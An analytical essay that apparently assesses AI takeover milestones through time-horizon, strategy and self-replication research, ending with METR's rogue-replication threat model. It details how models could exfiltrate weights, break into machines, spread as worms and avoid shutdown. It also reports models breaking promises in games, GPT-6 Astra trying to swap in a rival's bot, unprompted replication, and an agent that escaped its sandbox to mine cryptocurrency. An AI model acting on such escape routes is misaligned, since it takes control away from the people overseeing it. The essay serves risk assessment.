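METR concedes most of this. After expanding its set of tasks, it still described its intervals as very wide, although the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it has no strict rule for choosing them.

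The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which might bias the trend.

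An error of a factor of 2.3 matters little for judging whether AI is improving quickly, because at the current pace it amounts to about four months of progress, but it matters much more for judging whether a model has passed a particular level. From this source of error alone, a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, and the lower figure is below even the 20-hour level.

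Nguyen and Fithian argue that equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard for AI. They used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found human time a good predictor of difficulty across METR's tasks as a whole. But they warn that difficulty could level off again among much longer tasks, or rise unusually steeply, so nobody yet knows how much harder it is to go from 20 hours to 40.

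### Clean tasks

METR's tasks are also much tidier than real work. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. METR agrees that this matters. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically.

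METR replies that the right conclusion depends on how the number is used. In November 2025 it treated horizons as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the world, because agents had rarely done as well outside its tests. Using clean tasks strengthens that argument, since a model that fails on clean problems will probably do no better on messy ones. But it also makes a 40-hour result a poor reason for alarm.

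The tests are also limited by the range of subjects they cover. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of minutes in another skill that a takeover requires. In the November update, for example, models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

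### Long plans and the cost of failure

A takeover would presumably take many steps, so reliability matters as much as task length. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the plan has a 0.1% chance of working. With an 80% chance per step, it works 11% of the time. An agent would need about 93% per step for the plan to have an even chance. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high reliability, such as 99%, because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones.

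Retries change these figures greatly, but only where the agent can still try again after a failure. A programmer whose code crashes can fix it and run it again. An agent whose fraudulent payment alerts a bank may lose the account, and an agent caught copying itself may lose any chance to continue. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the agent can keep trying each step until it succeeds or a failure ends the plan, and that each attempt is independent of the last.

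| Chance that a failed attempt ends the plan | Ten steps at 50% each | Ten steps at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 31% |
| 20% | 16% | 61% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

METR's tests are closest to the bottom row, since an agent can usually correct its mistakes during a run without anyone trying to stop it. Much of a takeover would be closer to the top row. The many copies that Karnofsky imagines would help with work that agents can do in secret, such as searching stolen software for flaws. They would not necessarily help with other work, because one copy's failure could alert people to all the others.

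In practice, however, attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeded at the task or always failed, whereas the standard model predicts about 60%. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again. Suppose a plan has ten steps drawn at random from tasks like those GPT-5 attempted near its horizon, a third of which it never completed. The chance that it can do all ten is only 1.7%, so even unlimited retries could not raise its success rate above that.

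But an agent may be able to choose its steps. If it knows which tasks it does reliably and can make a plan from those alone, its chance of completing the plan is far higher than its average score suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the horizon at which an agent succeeds four times in a row is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If every task of a given length were equally hard, the gap would be larger, because four successes in a row would require an 84% chance each time, and METR's 80% horizon is already about four times shorter than its 50% horizon. The smaller gap suggests that an agent does some tasks of a given length much more reliably than others. The danger from an unreliable agent therefore depends partly on how well it knows its own limits, which a time horizon does not measure.

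Projects that last months are harder still to assess. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a half-life, with the same chance of failing in each minute a task would take a person. On that view, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has practically no chance of completing a project that would take a person 2,000 hours, or about a year. If its success rate instead followed a logistic curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, its chance would be about 4%. Both patterns look plausible for short tasks, but their predictions differ greatly for the long projects a takeover would require.

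Ord dropped the half-life idea in 2026 and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that horizon curves can't support that conclusion either. The curve can look the same if the risk of failure stays constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others, because the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task provide a little more evidence. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's analysis of these runs counts against a risk of failure that falls or stays constant during a task, which suggests that long plans may be harder than the curves would indicate. But the analysis requires assumptions that nobody can check with these data, and the result for the newer tasks depends on how METR obtained the human times.

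### After the warning level

The tests don't measure whether agents with a horizon of about a week have brought the dangers that the 40-hour level was meant to anticipate, but there is some evidence from outside the tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs on their own staff's work. For September 2026, he calculated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compared the same models on both sides, the gap narrowed to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

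These ratios are probably too large to take literally. Naam inferred the recent models' horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own measurements, and did so in a range where METR's tests were already unreliable. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks. Still, a gap this wide would remain after substantial correction, and it is in the direction METR had described. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a separate test of real work at the research group Epoch AI, found that no model met the standard the group expects of its employees.

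The evidence about AI research is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress on a set of benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase, but had no decisive evidence. This estimate can't be compared directly with METR's precursor, a tenfold speed-up of researchers, because overall progress also depends on chips. If researchers worked ten times as fast but had the same number of chips, overall progress would speed up less than tenfold. A company could also speed up progress by buying more chips.

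Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anyone can reanalyse the published time horizon, but not the best evidence about the precursor it was supposed to warn of.

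## Tests of strategy and long-range planning

AI agents can now carry out some very long plans. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. But the specifications were precise, and nobody was trying to make the agents fail. A takeover would also require strategic competence, the ability to choose and revise a plan over a long period while others try to defeat it.

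A politician who wants to become prime minister needs every part of this ability. She has to make judgments under uncertainty, such as whether the economy will recover before the next election. She has to model her opponents well enough to guess how they will respond to an attack. She has to hold together a coalition whose members want different things, and keep to her goal through years of distractions. She also has to know when to wait, because challenging for the leadership a year too early can end her career.

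Researchers have tested some parts of strategy and long-range planning far more than others. Forecasting contests provide hundreds of scored answers about uncertain situations, but hardly anyone has tested whether an AI system waits when it should.

### Judgement without an answer key

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results on tasks that require judgement, which they included because such tasks matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

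Both tasks use skills that a strategist needs when choosing between two plans that nobody can try out in advance. Designing a useful evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out and guessing how a result might mislead. Scoring an argument means telling a good reason from one that only sounds good.

The results are still weak evidence about strategy, partly because neither task includes an opponent. METR's own staff judged the evaluation designs, so the scores partly reflect their taste, and a good but unfamiliar idea might have scored poorly. Faisal notes that METR has few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

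The best AI systems have almost caught up with professionals at forecasting world events, but they are still worse than people at judging arguments. A plausible explanation is that developers can train and correct their systems on thousands of past forecasting questions, because every such question eventually gets a definite answer, unlike philosophical arguments.

Forecasting contests also leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Forecasters predict events they cannot influence, while a strategist has to predict what will happen if they act, including how others will respond. A politician may know that her rival has a 60% chance of surviving the year, but she needs to know how that chance changes if she attacks him now. The contest results are good evidence that ignorance of world affairs would not hold an AI system back, but much weaker evidence that it could plan against people.

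### Rivals and allies

Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study opponents and coalitions. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their written moves simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises. Cicero, Meta's 2022 system, combined a language model with a separate program for strategic reasoning and competed successfully against people, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) recounts. Across 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one. But Cicero could only play Diplomacy, so its success showed that engineers could build a strategist for one game whose rules were known in advance.

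General-purpose models had more trouble. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared how they played Diplomacy with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest planners in the test, did much worse when it could talk to the other players, and controlled fewer regions. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. An analysis of 1,864 messages found that models mostly proposed deals that were good for both sides, but most lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. The o1 result suggests that planning and handling other players are at least partly separate skills, and that a high score for one is a poor guide to the other.

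*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy. Models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to defend someone or stay neutral. They were especially likely to betray their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early on and rivals later. The paper treats the timing of these betrayals as evidence of real strategic reasoning.

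That may be right, but the rate of broken promises alone can't show it. A model might break a promise because betrayal helps it win, or because it failed to keep track of what it had promised. Breaking most promises of support also makes allies hard to keep, at least against opponents that remember. The usual opponents in these games were two small models, Mistral-Small and Devstral-Small, which the paper acknowledges may not represent the full range of strategic play. One model, Kimi-K2, changed its behaviour dramatically when it faced stronger opponents. All of these models are now more than a year old, so current models may not share their weaknesses.

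War games more closely resemble a struggle for power. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned about what their opponent believed and sometimes signalled actions they did not intend to take. In nearly all the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing.

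This is mainly evidence about the models' propensities, although newspapers reported it as a story about dangerous machines. It is harder to say whether the models played well, because nobody knows the best move in a nuclear crisis. The only measure of success is who wins under rules that the designer wrote. The models' refusal to back down could even be a sign of poor strategy, since a leader who never retreats gives up the chance to fight later on better terms.

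Cooperation gets less attention than conflict. Semafor's *Dungeons & Dragons puts top AI models to the test* (2026) describes a project at the University of California San Diego that used the game to grade how models work in teams, and against each other, over long periods. It is a reasonable test of coordination, but members of a Dungeons & Dragons party usually share a goal, so it is a weaker test of whether a model can hold together a coalition whose members want different things.

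### Long games and one overpowered card

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is the most detailed test of whether models can improve a plan through experience. Earthborne Rangers is a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and Epoch chose it partly because models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and takes notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours.

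The early results were poor. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had reached. The main tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so careless play shortens the day.

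| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds of play per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. Players build a deck before each attempt, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. The models could use eight of every ten attempts to experiment, but most kept building the same few kinds of deck. A written guide with an experienced player's advice raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble carrying out a good plan as well as finding one.

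This changed within three months. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the test was supposed to measure. Several other leading models scored about the same without it. Epoch now finds that leading models score above the median person on average, and occasionally match the best person. Epoch recruited only 15 people for the comparison, some of whom already knew the game, and two dropped out.

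Models have also started to learn from practice. In July, extra attempts made no detectable difference to their scores, or even lowered them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. An outside audit in July had argued that the way the test handled notes and memory held models back, and Epoch agrees that the test probably understates how much they can learn.

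Banning the card was sensible for a test of general learning, but it arguably removed the result that matters most for takeover, because a good strategist looks for the move that makes the rest of the contest irrelevant. Earlier models had used the card without working out how to exploit it fully. Most human players had presumably done the same, though the best of them had found the same trick as Astra. Astra has also looked for ways around a contest's ordinary difficulties elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a match on 2 October in which the model was struggling with the StarCraft program it had written and tried to avoid losing by swapping in one that a person had written.

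Earthborne Rangers has no opponent who studies the player and adapts. In the five-round tournament LLM Skirmish, models write scripts that fight each other in a strategy game, and can revise them between rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 71% of its first-round matches with simple, aggressive attacks, then had trouble learning from earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 at first focused too much on its economy, which left it open to attack, but it was dominant by the second round and kept improving. A one-round test would have given the wrong winner. These models date from late 2025, and their successors may not have these weaknesses.

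### Why strategy is the hardest component to measure

It often takes months or years to find out whether a strategic decision was right, and even then people disagree about whether the result came from good planning or luck. Computers therefore can't mark such decisions automatically, which slows down training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a program can check each answer immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up in coding and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

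Developers can train models most effectively on abilities they can measure, so the abilities with the fewest tests are probably also among the weakest. This is a mild reason to expect current models to be poor at strategy even where nobody has tested it, and a reason not to use progress on benchmarks to predict progress in strategy.

The samples are also small. Suppose one model's true win rate against another is 60%. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 200 games. If a person is involved and each game is as long as the opening of Earthborne Rangers, that would take 400 to 800 hours. Epoch now runs each model five times on its standard setting. Payne compared three models using 21 games. METR (2026) had ten business days of pre-release access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. Samples of this size can reveal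 a huge difference in ability but would usually miss a modest one.

Scores in a contest also depend on who else is playing. A model that beats every rival in a tournament may have faced only weak opponents, and it may do worse later against opponents who have studied its games. Programming benchmarks don't have this problem, because bugs don't adapt to earlier fixes.

Finally, games have fixed rules. Researchers keep adding new games, such as *Cattle Trade* (2026), in which models bluff, bid and bargain with one another. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) argue in *GENSTRAT* that testers can't confidently generalise from results on a fixed set of familiar games to the varied, messy situations in which people use AI. They instead have software generate new strategic situations, which makes memorised tactics less useful and lets testers draw a proper sample. Generated games still limit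 players to a list of legal moves, so players can't call a lawyer, leak a document or change the voting system halfway through.

Almost none of these tests measure whether an AI system knows when to wait. A game has a last turn and a final score, so a player who waits past the last turn loses. Outside a game, an AI system that was waiting for a better opportunity would look the same as one with no plan. A tester could give a model a long project in which acting early is tempting but would ruin the outcome, and see whether it holds back. But a model that is patient in a project with a known deadline might not be patient in a struggle without one.

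### A missing ingredient, or one that AI can do without?

Sceptics can use these results to discount other milestones. If a takeover requires strategy and AI systems are bad at it, then better hacking or faster programming gives them tools they can't use to gain power. An agent might break into a bank but not know how to proceed without getting shut down. On this view, even hundreds of impressive results in easily checked fields are weak evidence of takeover capability. Evidence from real work fits this argument. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could reliably do for its own staff grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. One possible reason for the gap is that real work usually requires more judgement than a benchmark does.

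As with any missing component, an apparent lack of strategic ability is reassuring only if takeover requires strategy and the tests would detect it. Tests of strategy are the least reliable of all. The July results from Earthborne Rangers looked like a clear failure to learn from experience.

The concerned camp can reply that AI systems might not need to be good strategists in the human sense. A person has to choose well because they can pursue only one career and make only a few big attempts, but an AI system could make up for mediocre judgement with speed, practice and large numbers of copies. The card game Slay the Spire illustrates the effect of practice. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading general-purpose models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes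 a specialised program that won 90 of 100 games at a top difficulty level. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million practice games in a month on one desktop computer.

Practice on this scale requires a simulator that is accurate and fast, and in which losing has no lasting consequences. Slay the Spire has such a simulator, but there is none for a contest with governments. An AI system could rehearse against other models playing officials, but it would learn to beat those models, and people might behave differently. The comparison is therefore strongest for the parts of a takeover that software can imitate well, such as breaking into a known kind of computer network.

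Using large numbers of copies raises a different problem, which is how to choose among their ideas. As an invented example, suppose a thousand copies each propose a plan and ten of the plans would work. A judge who is right about 80% of plans approves eight of the good ones and 198 of the bad ones, so a plan picked from the approved list has about a 4% chance of working. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 50%. More copies don't improve the odds in either case, because they add good and bad plans in the same proportion. This is why METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring arguments matters. Large numbers of copies help most when a computer can check which plan works, which it can't do for takeover plans.

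The concerned camp has a better argument, which is that AI could get better at strategy quickly. Anthropic defines dramatically accelerated research as progress that AI has sped up to twice the fastest earlier rate, and it has told investors that it may soon meet that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. AI would then become good at strategy along with everything else, perhaps before anyone had built a good test for it.

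This is an extrapolation, and AI research might speed up mostly in work that computers can check, while judgement improves more slowly. The slow progress on METR's evaluation task somewhat supports that possibility. But anyone who relies on AI's weakness at strategy as a safeguard has to retest it with every new model. Epoch's finding that AI did not learn from playing Earthborne Rangers was out of date in less than three months.

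## Tests of self-replication

An AI system that is poor at strategy could still be very hard to get rid of if it could copy itself. The simplest way to stop a misbehaving system is to switch off the computers it runs on, but this works only if people know which computers those are and can reach all of them. A system with copies on unidentified machines would survive the loss of any one of them, so it could fail and still wait for another opportunity.

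This is why autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computers and keeps copies of itself running on them without human help, became a leading milestone. It was also part of the best crux in the 2023 forecasting project. Published success rates for "self-replication" now range from 0% to 90%, and much of the difference comes from how much of the job the researchers did before the model started.

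### Four components

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) groups its tasks into 20 families, which cover the institute's four components of replication: resources, weights, installation and persistence. In one family, an agent has to open an account with a simulated cloud computing company. In another, it has to copy a model's files out of a server with some security.

The difficulty of each component depends on the model and on the route it takes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent running on one doesn't need to steal its own weights, whereas Claude or GPT would have to steal its weights from a company that guards them. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't have to pay for them, but it gives their owners a reason to find and remove it.

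The institute tested seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine families. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and an agent trying to avoid capture might not get ten attempts.

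Every model failed a simple version of the identity checks that banks use, though the institute expected later models to do much better as image generators improved. Models also had trouble getting past realistic protections for weights and setting up copies that would keep running. Some failures reflected unwillingness. A few models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

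According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all the tasks in its benchmark probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all might still be unable to combine them. The benchmark is therefore most useful while models are failing it, which may not be for much longer. Air and colleagues report that the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

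### Copying in a prepared environment

The highest success rate comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where researchers reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. A Llama model from Meta made a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and a Qwen model from Alibaba did so in 90%. The researchers had given each model software for running commands, a computer that already held its weights, and an instruction to replicate.

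In 2025, the Fudan group tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that the prompts included "prevent yourself from being killed". Some of the 11 were small, with as few as 14 billion parameters.

These models had to work out how to start a second copy and fix whatever went wrong, which tests their skill with computers. But any backup program can copy files, and the models already had the weights and a suitable machine. The results provide no evidence about whether a model could obtain a new computer or keep a copy running once someone tried to remove it.

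The Fudan researchers asked models to replicate or strongly hinted that they should. A study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested whether models would replicate without an instruction. According to Air and colleagues, it gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with software that starts and stops programs on them, then put the models under pressure in their work. More than half of the models tried to replicate. This is evidence about propensity but only weak evidence about ability, because the software is designed to make starting another copy easy. Adding copies is also a normal response to a heavy workload, so a model might do it without any wish to survive.

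A replicating program is also different from a replicating model. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had conflicting goals for the same piece of software. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware, which was an ordinary program and did not copy Claude's weights.

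### Copying to machines the model breaks into

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into and take control of another computer, transfer a model and its supporting software, and start a copy that answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
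| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came entirely from Claude getting better at installing the copy. Claude could already break into the target nearly every time, because the target was easy. The target ran a web application with one simple flaw, no defences, and stored login details that gave access to the whole machine. The researchers also supplied the target's address and made sure it had chips powerful enough to run the model.

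Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights, so the researchers had the Claude models install Qwen instead. The Qwen models often refused to try, and counting refusals as failures would lower Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19% to 7%.

In the most impressive run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next to India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and each step exploited a different flaw. This run was a demonstration, and chains were usually less reliable. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

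Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the main result sounded more dramatic than it was. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described it as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion steps. He expected criminals to use such agents long before one roamed the internet pursuing its own goals.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) fits that expectation. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The researchers built one that uses an open-weight model to plan a different attack on each target. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm began with no knowledge of the network, and on average it spread to 62% of the machines. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.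 When a machine was too weak to run the model, the worm ran it on a stronger machine it had already taken over.

This worm had to find its own targets, which Palisade's agents did not, but it had more help in other ways. The researchers wrote elaborate software that divided each attack into eight phases, stored the model's findings and stopped it from repeating failed attempts. They placed at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and installed no active defences. At first, the worm's model ran on computers outside the network, which stood in for earlier victims. Guan and colleagues argue that such software makes up for much of a small model's missing knowledge. If so, the result is strong evidence of what a skilled criminal could build, but weaker evidence of what an escaped model could do with only ordinary tools.

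### Cheap household devices

Palisade's method works only on computers with expensive chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a test on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 43 minutes per thousand tokens.

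In another test, Zhou and Freeman used cloud computers to imitate eight Android devices and had an AI worm try to spread to all of them. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, adds that it reached seven in the other trial and that the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, so GLM-5.2 was spreading a much weaker model than itself.

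Models small enough for everyday devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also found that copies could learn from their predecessors. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when each copy could read notes left by earlier ones, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

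Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the test was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the worm, the instructions told it to spread, and the devices required no password. Anthropic partly agrees. Its researchers call the results an upper bound because they left access open (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The test is much better evidence that a model can set itself up on unfamiliar hardware than that it can get into that hardware.

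### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What the researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Separate tasks, many with simulated services | Best model above 50% within ten attempts on 15 of 20 families |
| Fudan, 2024 | The weights, a prepared computer, an instruction to copy | Copies in 50% and 90% of trials |
| Fudan, 2025 | Prompts such as an order to avoid being killed | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves |
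| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Control of a cluster, no instruction to replicate | More than half of models tried to |
| Air and colleagues | The address of a weak server with suitable chips | Working copies in 0–81% of runs, depending on the model |
| Guan and colleagues | Attack software, a flaw on every machine | Spread to 62% of the network on average |
| Zhou and Freeman | Devices without passwords, an order to spread | A smaller model on all eight devices in four of five trials |

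A model could succeed in 90% of Fudan's trials and still fail RepliBench's identity check, because starting a program doesn't require the ability to get money and computers from institutions that are wary of fraud. A model that can install a copy on a new machine may also be unable to keep it there. Nobody in these studies tried to find and remove the copies, so the studies didn't measure whether a population of them could survive for months.

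Survival depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it:

R = n × p

Here n is the number of attempts a copy makes before it is removed, and p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. The population grows if R is above one and dies out if R stays below one. At the 6% success rate that Air and colleagues measured on the third machine, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. In their tests a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take less than a day. They also cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intruder.

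On these figures, the population would grow quickly, but the 6% applies to machines the researchers chose and weakened. If only one in a hundred of the machines an agent found was suitable, it would need about 1,700 attempts, most of which would give defenders a chance to notice it. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A realistic estimate of R would require tests on networks with few weak machines and with people defending them.

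### METR's threat model

METR's 2024 rogue-replication threat model describes how replication could become dangerous. First, a capable model gets out of its developer's control, because someone steals or publishes its weights or because the model copies them out itself. Agents running on the model then earn money, perhaps through fraud, and spend it on more computers, which run more agents. To avoid shutdown, they spread across many hidden clusters of computers, so that finding one cluster doesn't lead investigators to the others. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication once agents were competent enough, though in November 2025 it judged that OpenAI's agents were not competent enough.

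One objection is that the most capable models need too much hardware. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 63 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Running one copy would cost $1.4–2.2 million a year at the rental prices that Air and colleagues give. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one older chip, would cost about $9,000–18,000 a year. A model this small is easier to hide and pay for, but far less capable.

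Household devices don't solve this problem. A criminal network called Kimwolf once controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. According to 量子位, Anthropic's researchers calculated that an AI worm on that scale could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but the devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips. Anyone can rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour. An AI system could perhaps survive like this for a long time, but it would have very little power compared with the companies and governments trying to remove it. The calculation leaves out what the devices' owners could lose, such as passwords or control of a building's heating. Small models are also improving.

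Sceptics also doubt that rogue agents could earn enough to pay for their computing, since they would have to get past identity checks and compete with honest businesses. Agents could avoid this expense by stealing computers. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on its victims' chips. But defenders pursue an agent that steals computers more determinedly than one that rents them, so the objection becomes that defenders might stop the agent, not that it would run out of money.

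Pursuit is the hardest of the three to assess because nobody has tested it. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes, which a well-run company might notice. Air and colleagues reply that AI businesses move files of that size all the time, and that their agents varied their methods between runs. A network of many copies would also be hard to remove completely, since the surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. Patching one flaw stops an ordinary worm, but this kind may look for another. Defenders could, however, use AI to find and repair weak machines first, and Guan and colleagues propose adapting their own worm to do this.

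METR's threat model requires all of this to work at once, for months, against people trying to stop it. The studies so far have tested the copying and parts of the break-in, usually without an opponent. They weaken one reason for confidence, which was that models couldn't set up working copies of themselves on unfamiliar machines, but they don't satisfy the 2023 crux. If a takeover needs replication, the remaining obstacles are mostly how well people secure their computers and how fast they respond.

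### Replication outside a test

There seems to be no documented case of an AI system replicating itself outside a test as of early December 2026. Saxton quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't count as replication, since the OpenAI models obtained only information there.

Other incidents have involved single components, such as obtaining resources. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, built by scientists linked to Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

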